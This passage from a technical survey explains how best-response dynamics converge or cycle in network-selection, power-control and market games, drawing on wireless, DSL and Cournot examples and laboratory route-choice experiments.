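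Other changes can also break the loop. User 1 gains only 5% in the first move, so a threshold of 1.06, which requires a 6% gain, would make it skip b and go to c. Random turns would also help. In four of the six states both users would gain by moving, and play reaches an equilibrium if the one who is not next in the table moves first. A random order therefore completes a whole lap about one time in 16.

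Aryafar and colleagues add *hysteresis*, which makes a user's next move depend on its past ones. This guarantees that switching ends regardless of the order in which users move. When a user leaves one type of station for the other, it stores the speed it had just before leaving (h in step 2). It may return to the first type only if it expects a speed higher than h.

In the example, User 1 stores 9 when it leaves b in move 3. After move 6 it is back at a with 7.2 and could get 7.6 at b, but the rule blocks the move because 7.6 is below 9. User 1 can still move to the time-fair station c, because a and c are the same type. It does so, and play stops.

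The general proof replaces each trip to the other type with a visit to an imaginary private station, where the user's speed is halfway between its speeds on leaving and on returning. Hysteresis makes the return speed higher than the leaving speed, so the user gains speed both by moving to the private station and by moving back. A loop across two types would therefore imply a loop among stations of a single type, which cannot exist. Keshavarz-Haddad and colleagues extend the proof to any number of types, provided that each type would settle without the others and that a private station could belong to any of them.

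Hysteresis can also block a move that would help. Without station c, User 1 would stay at a with 7.2 megabits, even though 7.6 was available at b. No user would then move under the rule, but the final state would not be a Nash equilibrium.

### How long random turns take

Choosing the next player to move at random eventually ends the cycles in Milchtaich's congestion games with player-specific costs. Ackermann and Röglin (2018), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, ask how long this takes. They start with games in which every player chooses between two resources, and represent each player as a line joining its two resources.

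If the lines form a tree, with no closed loops, best responses always stop within 2n² moves, whatever the order of play, where n is the number of resources. If the lines form a circle, play can cycle, and the three devices on channels X, Y and Z are the smallest case. In a larger circle of this kind, if one unbroken stretch of devices is on their favourites and the rest are on their second choices, exactly two devices gain by moving. One move lengthens the stretch by one device and the other shortens it by one, so play never stops if the two moves alternate.

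With a random order, the stretch is equally likely to grow or shrink by one device with each move until its length reaches zero or n. Starting from k devices, this takes k(n−k) moves on average, or 2,500 for a circle of 100 devices with half on their favourites. Ackermann and Röglin prove that the average grows no faster than n² on any circle. For games with more choices, they conjecture that the expected time can grow faster than any polynomial, and their simulations of one family of games support this. The guarantee that play in a random order ends may therefore be of little practical use in a large network.

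### Networks with no equilibrium to find

Random turns cannot help if there is no equilibrium. In *Convergence Properties of General Network Selection Games*, Monsef, Keshavarz-Haddad and colleagues (2015) let stations give users different priorities, or weights, for example because one user is on a video call. A user with twice the weight of another receives twice as much data at the same station. In their example, User 1 can use stations 1 and 2, while Users 2 and 3 can use stations 2 and 3. All weights are equal, except that User 2 has double weight at station 3. The table gives the time each mover needs to receive a unit of data, so lower is better.

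| Users 1, 2 and 3 are at | The only user who gains by moving | Time per unit before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | User 1, to station 2 | 9 to 8 |
| 2, 2, 3 | User 2, to station 3 | 8 to 6.5 |
| 2, 3, 3 | User 3, to station 2 | 13 to 10 |
| 2, 3, 2 | User 1, to station 1 | 10 to 9 |
| 1, 3, 2 | User 2, to station 2 | 5 to 4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | User 3, to station 3 | 4 to 3 |

The last move leads back to the first row. Only one user gains by moving in each state in the table, so the order of turns makes no difference. In the two combinations missing from the table, all three users gain by moving. Any single move from either one leads into the loop, and if all three users keep moving together, they alternate between the two. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, and randomised best response would also go on forever.

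A threshold would also stop this loop. Moving from station 2 to station 1 cuts User 1's time by only a tenth, which makes it 11% faster, so with a threshold of η = 1.12 it would stay at station 2.

Monsef and colleagues looked for restrictions that guarantee play settles. One is for every station to set a user's weight to $R^\beta$, where R is the speed the user would get alone. They proved that play then settles for β = 0 (throughput-fair), β = 1/2 and β = 1 (time-fair). In their simulations it settled for every β they tried, but they have no proof for other values.

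They also tried a policy that lets a user move only if the new station's total load after the move would be smaller than the old station's load before it. Each user adds to the load in proportion to its weight and the time its data takes. In the example, this policy blocks User 2's move to station 3, because the load there would be 13 and the load at station 2 is 8. Play then stops at the second row of the table, although User 2 could do better for itself by moving.

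In their third solution, users give up some independence. A network controller approves a proposed move only if it improves a network-wide measure, such as total speed, by at least a set amount. That measure then serves as a potential function, whatever the weights are. In simulations with 16 stations and 20 to 200 users, a controller that used total speed produced faster networks than any of the policies users followed on their own. Requiring larger improvements shortened the process but left the network slower.

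### Devices that see only their own channels

The phones above can estimate their speed at every station in range. Félegyházi, Čagalj and Hubaux (2009), in *Efficient MAC in Cognitive Radio Systems*, study pairs of devices that know less. Each pair is one player and communicates through several radios at once, each on a different channel. A player can count the radios on the channels it is using but knows nothing about the other channels. If the channels are identical, the equilibria of interest spread the radios as evenly as possible.

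In each round, every player reorganises its radios with probability ρ. A player that reorganises computes the average number of radios on the channels it is using. It then moves its radio from any channel with at least one more radio than this average to a randomly chosen channel it is not using. Félegyházi and colleagues introduced ρ because players who all reorganised in the same round might keep reorganising forever.

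With so little information, play can stop at a state that is not an equilibrium. Suppose there are four channels and four players with two radios each. Three of the players use channels 1 and 2, and the fourth uses channels 3 and 4. Each player sees two equally busy channels, so nobody moves, although channel 1 has three radios and channel 3 has one. To escape such states, players also move with a second, very small probability ε when everything looks balanced. As a result, they occasionally leave a true equilibrium too.

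Félegyházi and colleagues simulated ten players with three radios each on eight channels, with ε = 0.00001 and rounds of 100 milliseconds. The players reached an equilibrium after about five rounds, or half a second. If each player draws once per round, ε causes a needless departure about once every 1,000 seconds. In the 5,000-second run they show, the players occasionally left the equilibrium and quickly returned.

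They report that efficiency reached one, on a scale where one is an equilibrium and zero means that all players crowd onto the same three channels. Because zero is such an extreme case, players who pick their channels at random already score about 0.8 on average, and an otherwise balanced network with one radio out of place scores 0.96. The half-second convergence is therefore better evidence for the rule than a high efficiency score.

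### Beliefs that settle while actions collide

Another way to damp reactions is to respond to the whole past instead of the last round. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the others choose at random with the frequencies it has seen so far, and plays a best response to those frequencies. *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues, 2010) applies this to transmitters that choose among channels. The game has a potential, so the observed frequencies always converge to a Nash equilibrium, but with two transmitters and two channels the actions themselves may not converge.

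The two-server game shows why if servers A and B stand for the channels. Suppose each user starts with a 40% belief that the other will choose A and gives this belief the weight of one past observation. A looks emptier, so both choose A. Each has now seen the other on A, so the belief rises to 70% and both choose B. The belief then falls to 47%, and both return to A. It next rises to 60%, then falls to 48%, and so on.

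The users' beliefs approach 50%, which is the mixed equilibrium. But the users collide in every round and wait two minutes each time, which is longer than in any equilibrium. Although averaging makes the beliefs change more and more slowly, each user's best response depends only on whether the belief is above or below 50%, so it keeps flipping.

Perlaza and colleagues show that this cycle lasts forever only if the gain from avoiding a collision is the same on both channels. If the gains differ, the users eventually end up on different channels, but this can take a very long time if the difference is small. Real transmitters would seldom face exactly equal gains, though nearly equal gains are plausible.

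### Ping-pong between vehicle networks

Engineers call repeated mass switching between networks the *ping-pong effect*. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Optimal Game Approach for Heterogeneous Vehicular Network Selection* how a small disturbance can start it among connected vehicles. If one of two equally good networks gets slightly worse, every vehicle switches to the other. They all switch back if the crowding there outweighs the original disturbance.

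In their system, vehicles broadcast their position and speed ten times a second. By default they use DSRC, a short-range radio that lets vehicles communicate directly, and they can switch to LTE, a mobile network, or to Wi-Fi. DSRC becomes unreliable with too many users, so the designers set a target of 30. A vehicle that hears x others on DSRC, where x is above the target, leaves with probability

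$$\rho\,\frac{x+1-30}{x+1}.$$

The fraction is the surplus divided by the number of vehicles on DSRC, including the one doing the calculation. With ρ = 1, this is the same idea as BALANCE. If 50 vehicles were on DSRC and the surplus was 20, then 20 would leave on average. But because each vehicle draws separately, more than 20 would leave 44% of the time, and some would have to come back. Zhao and colleagues use ρ = 0.5, so 10 vehicles leave on average and the chance that more than 20 leave is about one in 3,000. The surplus takes a few more rounds to disappear, but there is almost no overshooting. A similar formula brings vehicles back when DSRC has room.

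A second rule applies when a network performs badly for some other reason, such as interference. Each vehicle counts the broadcast cycles with unacceptable delay or data loss, and halves the count after a good cycle. It then leaves the network with a probability equal to half the count divided by the number of other vehicles it hears. The expected number of vehicles leaving is about 0.5 after the first bad cycle, 1 after the second consecutive one and 1.5 after the third. These vehicles start with a low probability of leaving and raise it while the problem lasts, whereas Aryafar and colleagues' phones start with a high probability and lower it after collisions. Starting low suits safety messages, because many vehicles switching at once could be worse than a few bad cycles.

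In a simulation with 50 vehicles, the number on each network settled within a second, or ten cycles. It never settled when the vehicles always picked the network with the best score. The stable state is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, because LTE and Wi-Fi scored better than DSRC but the rule kept vehicles on DSRC, which the designers wanted to use fully.

Zhao and colleagues also drove five vehicles round a test track for about five minutes, with each sending the messages of ten simulated vehicles. The number of simulated vehicles on DSRC stayed between 27 and 34. Each switched networks about once every six seconds, compared with twice a second when it always picked the best network. The numbers never fully settled, because lost messages made vehicles underestimate how crowded the network was and conditions kept changing along the track. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that five real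 transmitters compete less for the airwaves than 50 would.

### Taking turns inside a computer

Some wireless network designs still rely on users taking turns to change channel. In Cohen and Leshem's *Distributed Game Theoretic Optimization and Management of Multichannel ALOHA Networks* (2013), users pick a channel and then transmit on it in each slot with a fixed probability. This randomness reduces collisions between messages but does not determine who may change channel. The proof that channel choices settle uses a potential function and assumes that users update one at a time, in any order.

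In *Joint Cell Selection and Resource Allocation Games with Backhaul Constraints*, Ortín, Gállego and Canales (2025) avoid the delay of taking turns by running the game on computers in the network instead of on the phones. The phones only measure signal strength and report it. The computers then simulate users who take turns, in a fixed rotation, choosing a station, channels and transmission power. Each turn lasts only as long as its calculation, because no simulated user has to wait to receive news of the previous move.

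Every player's payoff is the sum of ln(1 + speed) over all users in the network. This sum favours fairness, because an extra megabit raises it more when it goes to a slow user than to a fast one. The sum is also the potential function, so play must eventually stop. In simulations small enough to solve exactly, the result was close to the best possible value.

The calculations can still be heavy. If each player is a user who chooses a station and the power on every channel at once, the number of options per turn grows exponentially with the number of channels. Ortín and colleagues therefore also try a version in which each player sets the power for only one combination of user, station and channel. By their formulas, this takes about 2,000 times less computation per round with eight channels and four power levels. In both versions, the computers need the signal strength between every user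 and every nearby station, and the capacity of the links between the stations and the rest of the network.

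## Transmitters dividing power across interfering channels

Most of the users discussed so far chose a whole resource, such as one server or one Wi-Fi station. A transmitter can instead divide its power among many channels in any proportion. When a channel gets crowded, the transmitter's best response may be to move a little power away, whereas a user with a single job would have to leave. Simultaneous updates can then converge without damping if the transmitters interfere with one another weakly enough.

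### Water-filling

A transmitter with a fixed power budget gets its highest data rate by putting more power where noise and interference are low. The exact rule is called *water-filling*. For each channel k, the receiver measures the noise plus interference and divides it by the strength with which its own transmitter's signal arrives. Call the result N_k. With power p_k, the data rate on the channel is proportional to log(1 + p_k/N_k), so a little extra power raises the rate in proportion to 1/(N_k + p_k). If this value differed between two channels in use, the transmitter could gain by moving power from one to the other. At the best division, N_k + p_k therefore has the same value μ on every channel in use, and channels where N_k is above μ get no power:

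$$p_k = \max(0,\ \mu - N_k).$$

The transmitter sets μ so that the powers add up to its budget. Suppose three channels have N_k of 1, 2 and 4, and the budget is 3. Then μ is 3, and the channels get powers of 2, 1 and 0. Power fills the channels like water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor, covering the deepest part first and leaving the highest part dry.

Each receiver measures the total interference on each channel, without needing to know its source, and sends the result to its transmitter. When one transmitter adds power to a channel, it raises the interference there for all the others, so each time it divides its power differently, the others have a reason to change their own division.

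### Telephone lines in a bundle

*Distributed Multiuser Power Control for Digital Subscriber Lines* (Yu, Ginis and Cioffi, 2002) treats water-filling as a game between broadband modems. Up to 100 telephone lines share a cable on the way to the exchange, and signals leak from one to another. Early modems sent at fixed power levels regardless of their neighbours, so a modem on a short line could drown out the weaker signal from a longer one.

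In the procedure of Yu and colleagues, the modems in a bundle take turns water-filling, each treating leakage from the other lines as noise, and the cycle then repeats. These are sequential best responses. For two lines, they prove that if the interference is weak enough, there is only one equilibrium and the procedure reaches it from any starting point. For more lines they relied on simulations, in which it always converged. Luo and Pang, in *Analysis of Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm for Multiuser Power Control*, later proved convergence for any symmetric interference, where the two lines in any pair disturb each other equally, and for some asymmetric cases.

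One simulation had eight lines, four 1,000 feet long and four 3,000 feet long. The first short line reached 32 megabits per second on its first turn, because no other modem was sending yet. The later ones got less, and the first line slowed on its second turn. All eight settled after two turns each. In a second simulation, a line from the exchange shared a cable with a line that started closer to the customers. The line from the exchange did not work without power control, but with it both lines could carry 1.4 megabits per second.

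Water-filling alone does not make a short line limit its interference with other lines, because a modem that maximises its own speed always uses its whole power budget. Yu and colleagues therefore added an outer loop that raises a modem's budget if its speed is below a target and cuts it if the speed is well above. Someone who knows the whole cable has to work out which targets are achievable, but only once, when planning the lines. Engineers at Alcatel later ran iterative water-filling on ADSL modems in a test bed, which they describe in *DSM in practice* (2004).

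### Ten transmitters and two channels

A small case shows when simultaneous water-filling works. Suppose n transmitters each split one unit of power between channels A and B, which are equally noisy. Each receiver picks up every other transmitter at a fraction g of the strength of its own. Let x_i be the share of its power that transmitter i puts on A. Setting the water level equal on both channels gives

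$$x_i = c - g\sum_{j \neq i} x_j, \qquad c = \frac{1+g(n-1)}{2},$$

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1. If it falls outside, the transmitter uses only one channel. For g between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium has everyone at one half.

Under a simultaneous schedule, suppose every share is above one half by the same amount d. Each transmitter sees n − 1 others that are too high by d, and responds by going to the other side by g(n−1)d. The shared error changes sign in every round and grows if g(n−1) is above 1. Differences between transmitters cause no trouble, because each round multiplies them by g. Simultaneous play therefore converges from any starting point only if

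$$g(n-1) < 1.$$

With ten transmitters and g = 0.2, the product is 1.8. The table shows how their power split changes when they start with 51% on channel A, first with full best responses and then with moves only halfway to the best response.

| Round | Share on A, full moves | Share on A, half moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 44.2% | 49.9% |
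| 4 | 60.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 50.0% |

When each transmitter moves all the way to its best response, all ten end up switching back and forth between the channels in a two-cycle, as the users of two servers did. If the noise on each channel is as strong as one transmitter's full signal, each transmitter's data rate is about a third lower than at the equilibrium.

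Under a sequential schedule, play converges for every g between 0 and 1, however many transmitters there are. The function

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2 + g\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j - c\sum_i x_i$$

serves as a potential, because each best response moves x_i to the value that makes V smallest while the other shares stay fixed. A move of size m lowers V by m²/2. For g below 1, V is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the equilibrium. The moves never stop entirely, as they do in a game with finitely many actions, but they shrink towards zero. In the example with ten transmitters, everyone is within 0.3 percentage points of one half after two passes.

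For two transmitters, g(n−1) equals g, so both schedules converge if g is below 1. At g = 0.5, two transmitters that start with all their power on A and update simultaneously move to 25% on A, then to 62.5%, then to about 44%, and eventually converge to 50%. If g is 1 or more, the game behaves like the two-server example. Under simultaneous updates, transmitters that start with all their power on the same channel switch back and forth forever, even though using separate channels is an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues give such an example, with two frequencies and two equilibria, to show that their condition on interference is more than a technicality.

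### Moving part of the way

In the last column of the table, each transmitter moves halfway from its current share to its best response. If it moves a fraction s of the way, with s at most 1, a round multiplies the shared error by 1 − s(1+g(n−1)) and the differences by 1 − s(1−g). The second factor is always between 0 and 1, so play converges if

$$s < \frac{2}{1+g(n-1)}.$$

For ten transmitters and g = 0.2, the step s must be below 2/2.8, or about 0.71, for play to converge. At s = 0.8, the swings still grow, because each round multiplies the shared error by −1.24. From an arbitrary starting point, convergence is fastest at s = 0.56, where each round removes 44% of the error. With 100 transmitters and the same g, the limit drops to 0.096. The safe step shrinks as more players affect one another, as it does for activation probabilities on networks.

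Under randomised best response with activation probability p, a transmitter's expected next share is the same as under damping with s = p. As long as no share reaches 0 or 100%, the average over many runs follows the damped path exactly, but a single run does not. Suppose the ten transmitters start at 51% and p is 0.5. On average five of them move, which changes the sum of all ten errors from 10 percentage points to −4. But if eight or more move, which happens 5% of the time, the sum falls to −12.4 points or lower, which is larger in magnitude than before.

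This randomness lowers the safe limit on p. For ten transmitters and g = 0.2, the expected squared distance from equilibrium shrinks only if p is below about 0.68. Between 0.68 and 0.71, the average over runs converges, but the spread between runs grows. Below 0.68, the random fluctuations die out because a transmitter close to its best response hardly moves when activated. In the two-server game, each move shifted a whole user, so even the last step to balance depended on chance.

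### Firms choosing how much to produce

Economists met the same condition long before engineers did. In the *Cournot* model of a market, named after a book of 1838, several firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the total output, and each unit costs c to make. If the other firms together make Q_i, the most profitable output for firm i is

$$q_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-c}{b} - Q_i\right).$$

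A firm cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit its rivals make. This is the linear model with g = 1/2, so simultaneous best responses converge only if (n−1)/2 is below 1, a result Theocharis published in 1960. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) summarise the equilibrium as stable with two sellers, oscillatory with three and unstable with more.

The table shows this for firms that each have an equilibrium output of 1 and start at 1.2. Output cannot be negative, so a firm produces nothing if its formula gives a negative number.

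| Period | Output of each of three firms | Output of each of four firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0 |

With three firms, output oscillates forever with the same amplitude. With four, the swings grow until all the firms shut down in one period and return in the next, each producing the monopoly output. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, prove that five or more firms with equal costs always end in this two-cycle unless their total output starts at exactly the equilibrium level. They trace the argument to the Swedish economist Palander, who stated it more generally in 1939. His stability condition is that n − 1 times the absolute slope of the firms' response must be below 1, or g(n−1) < 1 for a linear response whose slope has absolute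 value g.

Unequal costs can end the cycle by driving firms out. In one example from Cánovas and colleagues, a and b are 1, three firms have a unit cost of 0.8, and a fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. Starting from zero output, the low-cost firm ends up alone in the market, selling 0.4 units.

The equilibrium is the same in all cases, so the instability comes from the schedule and the step size. If the firms take turns, any number of them settle, since g is below 1. If they all move at once but only a fraction s of the way, they settle when s is below 4/(n+1), so three firms settle with any partial step and four with s below 0.8. Theocharis's prediction assumes that firms expect their rivals to repeat last period's output, even after many periods in which the rivals have not done so. Experimenters later tested this assumption with people in the laboratory.

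### Conditions for many links and channels

Real links differ in distance, power and frequency response, so no single g describes them. Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa (2007), in *Optimal Linear Precoding Strategies for Wideband Non-Cooperative Systems based on Game Theory*, replace it with a table of numbers, one for each pair of links. The entry for links q and r is

$$M_{qr} = \max_k \frac{\text{gain from transmitter } r \text{ to receiver } q \text{ on channel } k}{\text{gain from transmitter } q \text{ to receiver } q \text{ on channel } k} \cdot \frac{P_r}{P_q},$$

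where P is a transmitter's power budget and the maximum covers only channels that both links might ever use. The entries for a link and itself are zero. Their condition is that the *spectral radius* of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. A simpler test implies it: at every receiver, the entries for all the other links must add up to less than 1. In the model with two channels, every entry is g and the spectral radius is g(n−1), so the condition becomes the one above.

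If this condition holds, the game has only one equilibrium, and both sequential and simultaneous water-filling reach it from any starting point. The proof shows that water-filling is a *contraction*, meaning that each step shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed factor. Repeating the step therefore leads to the same equilibrium from every starting point.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the two-channel model, simultaneous play converges exactly when the condition holds, but sequential play also converges at g(n−1) = 1.8. When Scutari and colleagues drew random channels for 15 links, the condition held in 99% of cases if the interfering transmitters were about 4.2 times as far away as a receiver's own transmitter. Two earlier conditions for sequential water-filling required ratios of about 40 and more than 50. Links much closer together,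 such as those of neighbours in the same building, may still not meet the condition.

When the condition holds, simultaneous play is also faster. Scutari and colleagues derive a guaranteed rate at which the error shrinks. With n links, this rate is n times higher per time step when all links update together than when they take turns, so by this measure one simultaneous step reduces the error at least as much as a full pass of turns. They caution that both rates are only bounds, so comparing them could mislead, but the simultaneous version was also clearly faster in their simulation of 50 links.

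### What taking turns costs

Suppose each transmitter needs 50 milliseconds to measure the interference, calculate its new power division and apply it so that the others can detect the change. Updating 100 transmitters once each then takes 5 seconds if they take turns, or 50 milliseconds if they all update together.

Each pass may also achieve little. With 100 nodes and g = 0.2, taking turns in a fixed order shrinks the slowest part of the error by only about 3% per pass. When a node corrects its own share, it changes the total, and the nodes after it react to that change, partly undoing the gain. Cutting this error to a tenth takes nearly 70 passes, or more than five minutes. Simultaneous moves with s = 0.093 achieve the same in 30 rounds, or 1.5 seconds. However, the nodes have to know g and n well enough to keep s below 0.096, and a step of 0.1 already makes the swings grow.

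Drawing the next node at random helps a great deal. On average, each turn removes at least 0.8% of the amount by which V exceeds its minimum. To cut the distance from equilibrium to a tenth, this excess must fall to a hundredth, which takes at most about 575 turns, or 29 seconds. In random potential games with finitely many actions, a fixed rotation was the fastest order on average, but that result does not apply to this game.

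A compromise is to let small groups move together. If k nodes make simultaneous best responses and g(k−1) is below 1, V is certain to fall whenever any of them moves. With g = 0.2, up to five nodes can therefore update at once without damping. In groups of five, 100 nodes complete a pass in one second.

The order itself has to come from a central mechanism, as Scutari and colleagues point out, whereas simultaneous play needs only a common clock.

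A strict turn order also stalls when one node goes silent, because the next node keeps waiting for it. A time limit only partly solves this. If the limit is too short, a slow node may act after its turn has passed, at the same moment as the node that took over. A few such overlaps are harmless in the two-channel model, since small groups can safely move together. A long limit slows each pass. With a limit of 200 milliseconds, each dead node adds 150 milliseconds, so a pass through 100 nodes takes 6.5 seconds if ten are dead.

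### Updates at any time, with old measurements

Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa later studied uncoordinated updates in *Asynchronous Iterative Waterfilling for Gaussian Frequency-Selective Interference Channels* (2008). Each link can update at any time, some more often than others, and may use old measurements of the interference. The schedule only has to ensure that no link uses information from the future, no link stops updating for good, and every old measurement eventually goes out of use. If the spectral radius of M is below 1, play converges to the only equilibrium under every such schedule.

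For example, with five transmitters and g = 0.2, the product g(n−1) is 0.8. Suppose that all shares, including old ones that a transmitter might still act on, are within 10 percentage points of one half. Then a best response to any mixture of these values is within 8 points of one half. Once every transmitter has updated and no transmitter still uses the older measurements, all shares are within 8 points. The same reasoning then gives limits of 6.4 points, 5.1 points and so on. Delay makes each stage last longer, but it cannot push a share back outside the current limit.

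The same theorem covers a sequential schedule in which a link misses its turn, the order changes, or a measurement arrives late. It also covers partial steps, in which a link combines its old power division with the new one. Scutari and colleagues recommend partial steps if measurement errors make the power fluctuate while the channel itself is steady.

Above the threshold, taking turns helps only if each transmitter learns of the previous move before it acts. Suppose ten transmitters with g = 0.2 take turns, but each responds to the shares that the others had at the end of the previous pass. All ten then make the same choices they would have made in a simultaneous round, and the swings grow by a factor of 1.8 per pass.

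Taking small steps does not always lead to convergence when players update at different rates. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games*, study players who take small steps in the direction that lowers their own cost. In their three-firm market, small simultaneous steps reach the equilibrium. But if the first firm updates every period and the other two every second period, play diverges, however small the steps are. The first firm then moves twice as much relative to the others, which is enough to upset the balance between them.

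Wang and colleagues rule this out with a *dominance condition*. With suitable weights on the players, each player's own action must affect the slope of its cost more than all the other players' actions combined. In the linear model this is again g(n−1) < 1. If every player also updates at least once every B periods, play converges for small enough steps. The squared distance from equilibrium after T periods is at most of order B³ ln(T/B)/T, so longer gaps between updates can slow convergence considerably.

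The condition is stricter than necessary in games that have a potential. In the linear model, where any two players affect each other equally, small enough steps converge for every g below 1, even if some players update more often than others. The three-firm example has no potential function, because the first firm's output pushes the third firm in one direction while the third firm's output pushes the first in the other. Interference between wireless links is also seldom symmetric, because one receiver may be near a strong transmitter whose own receiver is far away.

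### Several stable states

All these guarantees apply to games with one equilibrium. Jaggard, Lutz, Schapira and Wright proved a general limit on updates without a fixed schedule. Their result covers players who have finitely many actions and follow fixed rules that depend only on what the others did recently. If there are two or more stable states, some schedule keeps the players from ever settling, even though everyone keeps getting turns.

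In the two-server game, the harmful schedule is simultaneous play. With more players it may be harder to find, but the theorem guarantees that one exists. The theorem covers best responses whenever ties do not occur, so no protocol based on them is guaranteed to work under every schedule in a game with several equilibria. Such a protocol can still be guaranteed to work under particular schedules, such as strict turns in a potential game. The limit also does not apply to randomised best response, because the players' coin tosses would have to reproduce the harmful schedule forever.

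### Buyers who respond in proportion

In one family of markets, players can act in any combination, however strongly they affect one another. In a *linear Fisher market*, each buyer has a fixed budget of money to bid on several goods, and each additional unit of a good is worth the same to a buyer as the last. A good's price is the sum of the bids on it, and each buyer gets a share in proportion to their bid. Under *proportional response*, a buyer who got 70% of their benefit from one good bids 70% of their budget on it in the next round.

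Suppose two buyers each have a budget of 1 and value two goods equally. Both bid 0.6 on the first good and 0.4 on the second, so the prices are 1.2 and 0.8. If each buyer then put all their money on the good with the best value at current prices, both would choose the second good, then both the first, and so on forever. Under proportional response, both next bid 0.5 on each good, because each buyer got half of each good and so the same benefit from both. The prices are then equal.

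Kolumbus, Levy and Nisan, in *Asynchronous Proportional Response Dynamics*, let an adversary choose any group of buyers to update in each step, as long as each buyer updates at least once every T steps. The prices still converge to the equilibrium prices, and except in special cases the bids converge too. The proof uses a potential function that, unlike the one in the load-balancing games, improves when any group of buyers updates, from one buyer to all of them.

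The update rule achieves this because each proportional response is only a partial step towards a best response. Kolumbus and colleagues show that if a single buyer repeats the proportional response while the other buyers' bids stay fixed, its bids approach its best response in a related game that has this potential. Nobody has to set the step size according to the number of buyers. The buyers in the example also did not need to agree on an order or know each other's values.

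Kolumbus and colleagues did not derive how fast the prices converge. They also assume that every buyer who updates sees the latest prices, and they leave open whether the result holds under arbitrary delays. The water-filling theorem allows such delays, but only if the interference is weak.

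## People choosing roads and output levels in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested predictions such as Theocharis's, of growing swings in a market with four firms, by paying people to choose roads or output levels over many rounds. Everyone chooses at the same moment, without knowing the others' plans. People usually avoid the extreme swings of simultaneous best responses. One proposed reason is *inertia*, the tendency to repeat one's last choice however well it did, because a person who often repeats a choice resembles a player with an activation probability below one.

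### Eighteen drivers and two roads

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) asked groups of 18 students in Bonn to choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With m drivers on the main road and s on the side road, the trip took 6 + 2m on the main road and 12 + 3s on the side road. Each driver earned 40 points minus their travel time. The students did not know these formulas, only that the main road was faster if both roads had the same number of drivers.

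In every pure equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and six take the side road. Both trips then take 30 units of time, and a driver who switched alone would need 32 on the main road or 33 on the side road. With 13 drivers on the main road, the trip takes 32 there and 27 on the side road. If every driver then chose whichever road had just been faster, they would all take the side road, then all take the main road, and alternate forever between trips of 66 and 42.

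Nothing like the two-cycle happened in any of the 12 sessions. The average number of drivers on the side road was within 0.17 of six in every session, but the number in individual rounds fluctuated until the end, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9. According to the travel-time formulas, these fluctuations lengthened the average trip by about 3%, whereas the two-cycle would have lengthened it by 80%.

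The drivers did not play the symmetric mixed equilibrium either, in which everyone picks the main road with probability 0.68 in every round. That equilibrium predicts slightly larger fluctuations than occurred in any session and 72% more road changes than the drivers made. Selten and colleagues conclude that play fluctuated around the pure equilibrium, in which six drivers take the side road. Any six could do so, which makes 18,564 pure equilibria, and the drivers had no way to agree on one.

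In half of the sessions, drivers learned only their own travel time after each round. In the other half, they also learned the time on the other road. The extra feedback reduced the standard deviation from 1.78 to 1.67, reduced the number of drivers who changed roads from 4.8 to 4.3 per round, and raised average earnings. Drivers who saw only their own road's time probably tried the other road occasionally to find out how busy it was.

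Information can also do harm if everybody reacts to it. Noussair and Qiao (2025), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, found that informing all drivers about congestion made traffic worse in the early rounds. Later, informing some or all drivers worked better than informing nobody. They explain this with simulated groups of six, in which informed drivers move towards the road that would have been better last time. This helps if few drivers are informed, but if too many are, they jam the new road. Informing half the drivers therefore works a little like an activation probability of one half, except that the same people respond every time.

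In every session in Bonn, drivers who changed roads more often tended to earn less. *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) reports the same pattern for roads whose conditions varied unpredictably.

### Staying because others will leave

After a slow trip, a driver may switch roads to avoid the crowd, which Selten and colleagues call the *direct* response. A driver who expects many others to do this may instead give the *contrary* response, staying after a slow trip because they expect the road to empty, and switching after a fast trip before the others arrive. Selten and colleagues scored each driver from −1 (contrary) to +1 (direct) and found that 44% scored above 0.5, 14% scored below −0.5, and the remaining 42% showed no clear tendency.

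Contrary drivers reduce the swings. Suppose that 76 of the 100 users in the two-server example respond directly, choosing the server that was emptier in the last round, and 24 respond contrarily, choosing the fuller one. This is about the ratio among the drivers with a clear tendency. The system swings between 76–24 and 24–76 instead of 100–0 and 0–100. The contrary users are always on the emptier server and wait 24 minutes, while the others wait 76.

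In the experiment described in *Contrarians do better*, contrary participants had shorter travel times than direct ones. Contrary users lose their advantage if they become the majority. If 60 users were contrary and 40 were direct, the contrary users would stay together on the same server in every round and wait 60 minutes, while the direct users shared the other. Meneguzzer (2023) likewise argues that contrary choices succeed only while a minority of drivers makes them.

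These tendencies may come from experience rather than fixed character traits. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical players who could take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. A player's probability of choosing one of these four rules was proportional to what that rule had earned the player so far, plus a small starting value. The players gradually came to behave differently, and many relied mostly on one rule. The simulated groups matched the real ones on six measures, including the size of the fluctuations and the number of road changes. However, only one of the 12,100 sets of starting values that the researchers tried produced this match, which weakens it as evidence.

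### Four firms that should have overshot

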